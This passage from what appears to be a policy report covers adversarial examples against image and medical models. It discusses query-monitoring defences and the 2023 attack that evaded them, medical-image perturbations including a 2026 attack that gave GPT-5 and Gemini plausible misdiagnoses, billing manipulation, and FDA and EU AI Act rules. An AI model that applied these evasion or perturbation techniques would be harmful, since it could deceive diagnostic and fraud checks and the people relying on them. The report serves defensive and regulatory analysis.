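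The blur beat an entry that used adversarial training, but this is weak evidence about which method is better. The adversarially trained system had an error rate of 39% on unaltered photographs, against 4% for the winner, so it recognised faces poorly even without an attack. The attackers in the challenge also did not adapt to the blur. An attacker who expects a filter can include it in the calculations, as LowKey's designers did with blurring.

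Screening looks for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious inputs. In the same challenge, the best detector missed 0.2% of the altered photographs and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the unaltered ones. Because attacks are rare, even these error rates would make most flags false alarms. If 100 in every million photographs are adversarial, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 35,000 unaltered ones, so only about one flagged photograph in 350 would be an attack. A deployer could reasonably ask for another photograph when one is flagged, but suspending the accounts of everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent users.

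### Giving attackers less to work with

Providers can withhold scores, round them or add noise to them, which hinders attacks that use the scores to estimate a gradient. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, an attacker who saw only the top label needed over 200 times as many queries as one who saw every score. But attackers who accept any wrong answer now need few queries even without scores, and transfer attacks need no scores. Honest customers also lose the scores they use to set thresholds and choose cases for review.

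Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvMind*, instead tried altering the answers enough to mislead someone estimating a gradient but not enough to matter to ordinary customers. Their system also inferred which wrong answer the attacker was aiming for, with over 75% accuracy after fewer than three batches of queries. Attackers who tried to hide their aim needed over 60% more queries. Pang and colleagues give a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial filter. At that price, a 60% increase would raise the cost of an 11,550-query attack from $28 to $44, which would hardly deter someone who hoped to empty a bank account.

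Query limits likewise affect only attacks that need many queries, and an attacker can spread those over several accounts. A deployer's own limit of, say, three attempts does not help if the deployer buys its model from a public API. The attacker can open an account with the same provider, adjust a picture there until it works, and then submit it once to the deployer. Only the provider could notice the earlier attempts.

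### Looking for series of similar queries

An attacker who adjusts a picture step by step sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical versions. Providers can use query monitoring to look for these series. The history of this defence since 2019 illustrates how defences and attacks follow one another.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea of detecting attacks by comparing an account's queries with one another. A neural network turned each query into a list of numbers, and the system measured how close a new query was to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. The system banned the account if they were too close. An attacker could therefore get around this defence by opening more accounts.

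*Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that compares queries from all accounts. It rounds each image's pixel values, cuts the image into segments and turns each segment into a short code. It keeps 50 of these codes as a fingerprint and rejects a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one. Every attack failed in its designers' tests. The system clears its stored fingerprints once a day, but the designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete an attack.

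In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used rejections to defeat defences that block queries too similar to earlier ones. Their attack first sends pictures with varying amounts of change to find out how different two queries must be for the system to accept both. It then keeps its steps just beyond that distance, and draws a new random change whenever the system rejects one. Against Blacklight and three other defences, the success rate of the best attacks rose from near zero to almost 100% on several collections of images.

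Making the similarity test stricter catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers, such as those whose security cameras send one almost identical frame after another. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to tell these cases apart. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores in an attack depend on one another over time, while the scores for camera frames should not. Their system first uses secret random choices to look for similar pictures, then checks the scores for this dependence. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences and raised false alarms for at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack.

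This is progress, though Blacklight's results looked as good until someone designed an attack to evade it. A provider would also have to keep some record of every customer's inputs, which is awkward when the inputs are faces or medical documents.

Monitoring can sometimes hinder transfer attacks too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed monitoring as a defence against model copying. In Papernot and colleagues' method, each new training image was a slightly changed version of an earlier one, so the queries formed the kind of series that monitoring is meant to detect. But most recent attacks use public models as substitutes. Query monitoring doesn't stop these attacks, because the attacker makes the picture elsewhere and sends it only once.

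### Controls outside the model

Even if an attacker fools a model, the system that uses it may still make the right decision. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries, and deep learning is most useful at the end, for the few events that remain. The system also delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change worked.

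Layers of defence help most when they rely on different evidence. Several image models may fail on the same perturbation, as Papernot and colleagues' vote among five models showed. A payslip from an employer, a repair bill or a call to the customer's known number does not depend on the image's pixels. Such evidence protects against both perturbations and cruder tricks, unless the attacker has forged it too.

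Human review works against most adversarial examples by definition, but only if the reviewer sees the original input. Someone who checks only a score, or a general-purpose model's written description of a photograph, will repeat the model's mistake. Deployers also have to choose which cases to review. Reviewing every refusal protects people whom the system wrongly turns away, but it misses impostors whom the system accepts, and nobody appeals against an acceptance. Reviewing a random sample of accepted cases can catch some of them. If reviewers see 2% of accepted cases, a single successful attack will probably go unnoticed, but they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 50, assuming independent samples. Review helps little where people are easily fooled too, as with cloned voices.

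Secure capture makes it harder to alter a picture between the camera and the model. A deployer can require its own app to take the photograph, refuse uploaded files, and have the phone sign the picture so that later changes can be detected. This would block digital perturbations, whether the attacker used queries or a substitute model to create them. Some of Cao and colleagues' respondents said that companies already protect the path between camera and model well, which makes tiny perturbations hard to use. A modified phone may still feed false images into the app, and signatures don't help against makeup, glasses or a coloured bulb in front of a genuine camera.

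Rules about how people take the picture can help protect face recognition systems. Cao and colleagues used a coloured bulb to get a printed photograph past a complete research system up to 88% of the time. When they tried 500 photographs on two companies' checks for live faces, only 10.6% and 3.2% succeeded. This was partly because the companies asked for pictures that included the area around the face, which revealed the edges of the paper, and partly because one company often rejected photographs taken in coloured light. The researchers could not adjust their colours to the commercial systems, so a persistent attacker might do better.

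### What a regulator could reasonably require

No regulator could reasonably demand a model that never fails on adversarial examples, because nobody knows how to build one. Musser and colleagues point out that companies often cannot fix these weaknesses as they would an ordinary software bug, since retraining may be expensive, make the model worse or not work at all. A fixed minimum for robust accuracy would also be a poor rule, because a provider could meet it for one attack budget and one set of images with a model that makes more errors on honest users' ordinary inputs.

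Rules could instead require providers to test their models and tell deployers the results. A useful report would include the error rate on unaltered inputs, the attack success rate, the attack budget, the number of queries and whether the attacker knew about the defence. Testing would start with simple, visible tricks, because attackers start with them. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that tests models against perturbations measured in several ways, since a model that resists one kind of change may fail on another. Gilmer and colleagues note that if a defence seems to work better against an attacker who knows more, the tester has probably carried out the stronger attack incorrectly. Musser and colleagues recommend that governments provide testing facilities or make outside audits possible, rather than only write standards.

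Deployers control the rest of the system, so the duties outside the model belong mainly to them. Where a wrong answer could deprive someone of a job, a loan or access to their money, a regulator could require deployers to get a second source of evidence or have a person review the original input before the decision takes effect. It could also require secure capture where the deployer supplies the app, though not where people must be free to send documents from elsewhere. Existing technology can do all of this, and most of these measures would also reduce ordinary errors.

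Deployers should also report confirmed attacks and keep original inputs long enough to investigate complaints, with strict limits on access to those that show a face or a medical record. A driver whose selfie is rejected may never learn whether the cause was bad light, a biased model or an altered picture. Stored inputs would let investigators check the cause and would gradually show whether the sceptics are right.

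## Medical images and insurance claims as a policy case

American health insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and they increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims to approve. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science* by medical and legal researchers, argued that this gives many people a reason to manipulate the models' inputs. It was the fullest early attempt to develop a policy response to the technical weakness, and it drew on experiments that some of the researchers had released in April 2018.

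### Three diagnoses reversed

For those experiments, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three models by retraining the same public image network on public medical pictures. One was trained to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, another a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. None of the models was a product, and no patient or insurer relied on their outputs, though some clinics were already starting to use systems of similar design.

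The researchers tried two kinds of change. The first is an invisible change, made by repeating the fast attack by Goodfellow and colleagues in 20 small steps, that alters no pixel by more than 0.02 in total. The second is a visible patch, computed once to work on any picture and in any position. For the white-box tests, which assume full access to the model, they computed the changes on the target model itself. For the black-box tests, they used a separately trained model of the same design. The table shows how often each model was right.

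| Input | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control that used patches made from real pictures of the opposite diagnosis. These did much less damage, so the computed patches were not working just by covering part of the image. The models also stayed confident under the black-box invisible attack, averaging between 91% and 93%, so reviewing low-confidence cases would again have missed many of the errors.

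The black-box attacker had the advantage of knowing the target network's design. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is realistic in medicine because most successful systems are retrained versions of a few public networks, and developers publish their designs for review. They judged by eye that the small changes were invisible and did not ask doctors to look for them.

### Why a small change can be worth money

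The policy argument starts with billing. After a visit, the doctor or hospital sends the insurer a list of codes, which determine the payment once the insurer approves them. Insurers process billions of claims a year, far too many for people to read closely, so software makes many of the first decisions. In those cases, a claim has to get a favorable output from a model before any person looks at it, and the people who write the claim profit from that output.

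Many healthcare providers already shape their claims to get paid more. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed (upcoding), and some exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthetic. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues estimate medical fraud at $250 billion a year. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019) adds that hospitals spend up to $99,000 per doctor per year on billing, and that some were already buying software to optimise it. Finlayson told Axios, in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), that these billing practices could be considered "proto-adversarial attacks".

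Suppose an insurer will pay to remove a mole only if a machine-learning model confirms from a photograph that it is melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could send a photograph of another patient's cancer, and sceptics expect real attackers to prefer easy options like this. But X-rays and photographs of skin and retinas are often as individual as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare the picture with the patient's earlier ones. It could also search for the same picture in old claims. A perturbed photograph of the patient's own mole passes both checks. If the dermatologist perturbs only photographs of borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, even a human reviewer may not be able to settle the diagnosis.

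This is a good reply to the sceptics because it identifies a check that would remove the easier option. But it depends on insurers adopting both image models and identity checks, and in 2019 Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything.

When such a fraud works, it harms patients as well as the insurer. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A wrong answer from the model would have led to the same patients having unnecessary surgery.

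Insurers may also have an incentive to alter images. If official guidelines required them to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic damage, an insurer could perturb mildly positive images to avoid paying for some operations, and some patients would lose their sight as a result. A drug company could perturb scans taken after treatment so that a model measured smaller tumours. These cases are hypothetical, but they show that doctors are not the only possible attackers and that insurers cannot be assumed to protect the images from tampering.

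### From noise to camera angle to billing code

Adding computed noise to a photograph of a mole would clearly be fraud, but Finlayson and colleagues point out that other changes can also alter a model's output without anyone submitting anything false. Rotating a picture to a particular angle can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist is free to hold the camera at any angle. In their example of a model that predicts opioid abuse, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" lowers the patient's predicted risk from high to low.

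In one real example, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The resulting claim omits the code for metabolic syndrome, but every code on it is accurate.

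Choosing among real pictures is just as hard to condemn. Doctors often take many images of a patient, and Finlayson expects that people who would never send a fake image would be comfortable sending the real one most likely to succeed. Each extra photograph gives them another chance, as repeated attempts do at a voice check. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of photographs of harmless moles, and its errors were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that it would flag at least one of ten photographs of the same mole. A doctor with a similar model on the office computer could use it to look for an angle that works.

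A rule could draw the line in several places, but none is satisfactory. A ban on false statements would cover upcoding, but not choosing the angle of a photograph or leaving out a code. A ban on altering image files would cover added noise, but nothing done before the photograph is taken. A ban on choosing inputs for their effect on a model would cover all of these, but also a doctor who has learned how to write a claim that gets paid. It would also require proof of intent, which the submission rarely contains. For example, a photograph taken at an odd angle by accident is identical to one the doctor picked after trying fifty angles.

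A further difficulty is that an altered claim sometimes leads to the right decision. If a patient is entitled to treatment and the insurer's software would refuse it because of an unlucky pair of codes, leaving one out corrects the mistake. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient desperately needs a strong opioid and adds phrases to the record to get the prescription past the insurer's risk model. The doctor may be right, or may be one of the overprescribers the insurer built the model to stop.

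Under the usual definition, the opioid request is an adversarial example only if the patient should not have had the drug. Finlayson's broader definition covers any input crafted to influence a model. It is more useful for predicting behaviour, since doctors have the same incentive whether or not the patient should have the drug, but it is a worse basis for punishment. Finlayson also reports that most clinicians he spoke to felt they got no formal feedback on why insurers refused claims. Clear reasons for refusals and a quick appeal to a person would remove the honest doctor's excuse for gaming the model, which no technical defence can do.

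### A fingerprint at the moment of capture

The most concrete proposal in the *Science* article is to store a hash of each image when the camera takes it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, and with a modern hash function nobody can practically make a second file that matches the first. If an investigator later suspects tampering, they can compute the hash of the file the model received and compare it with the stored one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the government could require this by extending the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal rules on how laboratories handle patients' samples.

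In the earlier work, Finlayson and colleagues also proposed that a third party, rather than the insurer or the hospital, should run the model on the raw images. How well either remedy works depends on who controls the camera and the file at the point where the change happens.

| Change | Who controls that step | Fingerprint at capture | Third-party analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the stored file | Hospital or practice | Reveals it | Prevents it, if the camera sends images directly |
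| Noise added after the claim arrives | Insurer | Reveals it, if an outsider can compare | Prevents it |
| Patch on the lens, or a chosen angle | Whoever holds the camera | No help | No help |
| Sending the best of several images | Doctor | No help, unless the camera logs every image | No help, unless the camera sends every image |
| Choice of words or codes | Doctor or billing staff | No help | No help |

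Someone other than the suspect has to keep the hash, because a practice that stores both the image and its hash can replace both. Routine compression or resizing also changes the hash, so the hospital would have to keep the original file for an investigator to tell a harmless conversion from an attack.

The researchers themselves note that an ophthalmologist could defeat their remedy by fixing a computed patch to the camera lens, because every photograph would then carry both the attack and a valid fingerprint. In their experiments, though, they added patches to the files digitally, which is easier than making one work through a lens. The patch would also appear in every picture the camera took, so a reviewer who opened a few files would notice it.

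Fingerprints therefore work best when the person taking the picture gains nothing from the claim, such as a technician in a large hospital's X-ray department, and worst when a dermatologist owns the practice, takes the pictures and bills for the work. Billing codes and clinical notes, where most of the existing manipulation happens, have no moment of capture. A hash can show that someone edited a note later, but not that the doctor originally worded it to influence an algorithm.

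### Acting early or late

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the *Science* article, had written about the "procrastination principle" in the design of the early internet. The network's designers left many problems for users to solve at the edges once they arose, which kept the network simple and flexible. Finlayson and colleagues ask whether medicine should do the same. Early rules might guard against the wrong attack, burden hospitals and slow down useful systems, but waiting would mean having to change systems that hospitals already depend on.

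Waiting to address adversarial attacks is unusually risky in medicine because medical software can be slow and expensive to change. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most American hospitals still used a coding system published in 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990. Estimates of the cost of switching ran up to $20 million for a major health centre.

The choice looks less stark when each remedy is considered separately. Keeping original images and their fingerprints is useful whatever form the attacks take, and would also help in ordinary disputes over altered records, so there is reason to start early, while hospitals are still buying the equipment. But the *Science* paper rejected banning vulnerable models until someone makes them robust, because a ban could deny millions of patients better care. Regulators who had chosen a ban in 2019 would still be waiting for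 robust models. Adversarial training would also make the models less accurate, which would mean more wrong diagnoses for patients whose images nobody has tampered with.

Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern for machine learning in health care, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and ranked problems such as bias and changes in the patient population above them. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would use them to injure patients, since people had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few seemed to want to. But he worried that senior people at hospitals and insurers, who were investing heavily in these models, had generally never heard of adversarial attacks.

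### Attacks on medical models in 2025 and 2026

The attacks have changed. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to make general-purpose and medical AI models give a wrong diagnosis that a doctor might believe. The chest X-ray test of M-Attack-V2 did not require the wrong answer to be believable.

The attack first finds the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it unchanged. An AI model writes a plausible false diagnosis, which the attack prints on a blank image and uses as the starting point for its target. The attack then alters up to ten square areas of the background, by at most 16 brightness steps, so that four public versions of CLIP encode them similarly to the target. The calculation also shifts the substitute model's attention from the diseased area towards the background. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain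 tumour described the altered scan as normal.

The results on commercial models are harder to interpret. The score combines an AI judge's rating of how far each answer shifted towards a believable error with a measure of how similar the two images were, so it is not a success rate. The attack scored about 0.41 out of 1 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.67 on the open model InternVL. Ghosh and colleagues write that the GPT-5 score nearly doubles the strongest rival's 0.225, but their table gives an older attack 0.33. The study shows that plausible misdiagnoses are possible on such models, but not how often a fraudster could count on one. The attack is likely to be weaker on images with little background, such as tissue slides.

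Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, dropped the limit on pixel changes. They used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to redraw each X-ray from a noisy version of itself, guided by the phrase "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts how the phrase guides the generator until a research classifier misclassifies the redrawn X-ray. This requires the classifier's gradients, which a prediction API does not return.

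The researchers measured the attack's effect with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The attack reduced the AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56 for a single lung condition, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 when the models tested for many diseases at once.

Unlike the 2018 experiments, this one checked how clinicians read the altered images. Their reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease test but only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In about a quarter of the multi-disease cases, the redrawing may have changed the medical evidence itself, in which case a different answer from the model would not be an error. A fingerprint would detect all of these images, since each is a new file.

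Researchers have also attacked smaller components. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) targets public software that converts medical images into codes for other models to use. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiology that alters each image and checks how the prediction changes. It reports unusually high detection rates, cites the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength, and concludes that hospitals could use such models "without fear" of falsified data. Many earlier defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, so a hospital should wait until other people have tried to defeat this detector before relying on it.

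None of these published studies reports a computed attack on a real insurer. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack in health care, only cruder billing practices, and the later studies test models in the laboratory. An attack on a claims system could be hard to document, because a claim with one true code missing looks like any other claim. The likelier explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that trial and error with codes already pays well enough to leave little need for computed ones.

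### What American device rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A law passed in December 2022 gives makers of "cyber devices" specific security duties under section 524B of the federal device statute (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). Cyber devices contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA includes even devices with only a USB port. When applying to sell a cyber device, the manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, list the device's software components and show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

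The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is not binding. It recommends that devices check all incoming data for changes made in transit or in storage, which would catch noise added between the scanner and the model. It also warns that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity". The fingerprint has this weakness, since a photograph taken through a patched lens can deceive the model even though nobody has altered the file. The guidance further recommends checking that outside data has the right format and falls within safe limits, but a perturbed X-ray would normally pass both checks.

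FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued in January 2025, comes closer to addressing adversarial attacks. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) reports that the draft lists "model evasion", or inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats manufacturers should address. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI.

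The draft already seems to matter in practice. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about security specific to AI devices. The agency has also recognised an industry report that lists adversarial evasion as one of 15 types of threat. Reviewers can therefore ask a manufacturer about altered inputs even without a final rule. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) goes further and calls for mandatory robustness tests before approval.

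Even mandatory tests would leave most of the problem described in the *Science* paper unsolved. Section 524B applies to the manufacturer seeking to sell the device, but the doctor who takes an image, the hospital that stores it and the insurer that receives it are the ones with a motive to alter it. Software that only decides whether to pay a claim would probably not count as a medical device, since it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. An insurer that wants trustworthy images could require fingerprints and original files before paying, without waiting for the FDA. Because the insurer also has a motive to alter images, someone else would have to impose the same requirement on it to protect patients.

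## The European Union's rule on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against adversarial examples, among other attacks. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring or credit, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and lawyers and engineers are still working out what it requires.

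### The five paragraphs of Article 15

1. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.
2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
3. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.
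4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup plans can contribute to this. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
5. The system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph lists tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality (such as copying the model) and "model flaws".

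Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Accidents and attacks

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these terms with those of machine-learning research and concludes that "robustness" in paragraph 4 covers accidental disturbances, while "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. Engineers, however, usually call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness". If the age checks described earlier were high-risk systems, lipstick that a girl wears every day would be a robustness issue, and stubble that a boy draws on to fool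 the check would be a cybersecurity issue.

The wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have less control over what attackers do. But a bad camera or a dishonest applicant can produce the same altered photograph, and the file may not show which did, so a provider has to test for both.

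EU texts do not all separate accidents from deliberate attacks in the same way. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 includes accidents among cyber threats, yet a certificate issued under it can count as proof that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The AI Act's preamble puts resistance to attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think this wording is left over from ethics guidelines of 2019, which did not treat cybersecurity separately.

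Measurement is a more practical problem. The Act does not define accuracy, and researchers usually measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when they alter the inputs, so the result depends on how they measure accuracy. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications and should refuse 50 of them. Its model correctly refuses 45 of those and correctly accepts 940 of the other 950, for an accuracy of 98.5%. If all 50 ineligible applicants then submit successful adversarial examples, accuracy falls only to 94%, even though the model now accepts everyone it should refuse. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks a metric that makes its system look good.

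The Act also regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results, but the Act gives no method for combining them. It does not define "consistent" performance either. A provider could measure how much accuracy varies over time, but the Act sets no limit on the variation. The Act's term "model flaws" has no settled technical meaning.

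Nolte and colleagues propose a test for one undefined term, "AI-specific" vulnerabilities. Under their test, a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with fixed rules written by people would remove it. A forged payslip fails this test because it would also deceive a simple rule that compares income with a limit. Invisible characters in a text might also fail because they can defeat an ordinary search for forbidden words. A provider would still have to address them, because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers all system vulnerabilities.

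### Which decisions count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. They include:

- selecting job applicants, and decisions about promotion, dismissal or the monitoring of workers
- admission to schools and universities, and the marking of students' work
- eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, and decisions to reduce or reclaim them
- credit scores, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance
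- several police uses, such as judging the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending
- applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data.

Two exclusions keep many of the checks that researchers have attacked off the list. The entry on biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The table applies the list to some of the uses discussed so far, assuming they all take place in the EU.

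| Use | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a loan applicant | Yes | The credit entry covers it |
| Searching a police database for a face from a security camera | Yes | This is remote biometric identification |
| A bank's voice or face check | No | It only confirms a claimed identity |
| Bank software that flags possible fraud | No | The credit entry excludes it |
| A courier's selfie check | Unclear | It confirms identity, but it can also end someone's work |
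| A private health insurer's decisions on claims | Probably not | The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing |
| Comment moderation | No | No entry covers it |

So Article 15 would not require a bank to protect its voice check against altered clones of a customer's voice, even though a false match can cost the customer their savings. Banks have other security duties and a financial motive to protect the check, which may be why legislators left such checks out of the rule. Those duties and that motive do less to protect a customer whom the check wrongly locks out.

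The courier's case is harder to classify because the exclusion for identity checks belongs to the biometric entry, and the employment entry separately covers software intended for monitoring workers or for decisions about ending their contracts. A court could therefore treat a selfie check that suspends accounts as high-risk. A separate directive on platform work gives couriers more direct protection by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend an account. EU countries had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

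The benefits entry has no exception for fraud detection. Software that flags claimants as suspicious, and so leads an agency to cut their payments, probably counts as high-risk even though similar software at a bank would not.

A provider can also argue that its system falls outside the list because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document this argument and register the system, and it cannot make the argument if the system profiles people. An image reader that only sorted uploaded documents by type might qualify, but one that judged their contents would have a much weaker case.

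### An applicant who is allowed to submit the file

Someone who breaks into an agency's server is plainly an "unauthorised third party". The phrase fits less well when an applicant uploads an altered photograph through the agency's form, because the agency invited them to submit a photograph.

On a narrow reading, "unauthorised" describes a person who has no right to use the system, so paragraph 5 would not cover this applicant. On a wider reading, it describes a person who has no right to do what they are doing. Paragraph 5 would then cover the applicant, who may submit a photograph but has not been authorised to change the system's output by exploiting a weakness in it.

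The wider reading fits the rest of the Act's paragraph better. An adversarial example reaches a model as an input, and the person who stands to gain most from it is often entitled to send inputs. If the duty excluded attacks by everyone with that right, the explicit mention of adversarial examples would cover little more than stolen accounts and files altered on the way to the model. The Act's preamble also refers to "malicious third parties", a description of motive rather than access. Preambles are not binding, but as Nolte and colleagues note, the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight.

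The draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems supports the same reading. It defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which someone puts instructions into their own input to the system. Its drafters evidently thought that a person using the ordinary input channel could be an attacker. The plain meaning of "unauthorised" in the binding text weighs against this reading, but courts have not yet interpreted the word because the duty does not yet apply.

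Even the wider reading does not cover every attacker. An insurer that altered a patient's scan to avoid paying for surgery would be the system's deployer, so the insurer would be hard to call a third party.

The Act also limits which harms count. Nolte and colleagues point out that it addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An applicant who tricks an agency into paying an undeserved grant mainly costs it money, which does not obviously harm any of these. An impostor who diverts another person's benefits harms that person's rights. Since protection must suit the risks, a provider might have to do more against the impostor than against the dishonest applicant. The two risks are not fully separate, however, because losses from fraud can lead an agency to raise its thresholds and refuse more honest people.

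### A benefits agency that relies on someone else's image API

In a hypothetical case, a city's benefits agency gives housing assistance to tenants whose homes are unfit to live in. Tenants and landlords upload photographs of the rooms. The agency uses one company's software, which sends each photograph to a general image API run by another company. The software converts the API's output into a severity score from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing assistance if the score is below 60. A tenant could perturb a photograph to raise the score for slight damp, or a landlord could do so to lower the score for serious damp.

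| Company or body | Role | Main duties | What it can do about altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image company | API supplier | Give the software company the information and access it needs | Disclose known weaknesses and monitor queries |
| Software company | Provider | Meet Article 15, manage risks and write the instructions | Test the system, screen images and build in a second source of evidence |
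| Benefits agency | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, keep logs and assess the effects on people's rights | Look at the original photograph or send an inspector |

The software company bears the main duty but can neither see nor retrain the model, so it depends on the supplier's help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed two provisions on such help in July 2026. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

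A different rule applies when someone turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. An API supplier therefore has a reason to prohibit such changes in its terms and argue that it sells a finished system. The software company would reply that it bought a component, for which the Omnibus provides no such exemption. If the supplier refused to help, the software company would remain responsible under Article 15 and might have to find another supplier.

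The supplier's other duties depend on its model. A service that only labels images has no separate cybersecurity duty under the Act. The supplier of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build on it. If the model also poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the supplier must carry out adversarial testing and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues infer that this covers the kinds of attack listed in Article 15, but they find no equivalent duty to withstand accidental disturbances. They also doubt that "adequate" differs in meaning from "appropriate", because the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions of the Act each use one word for both.

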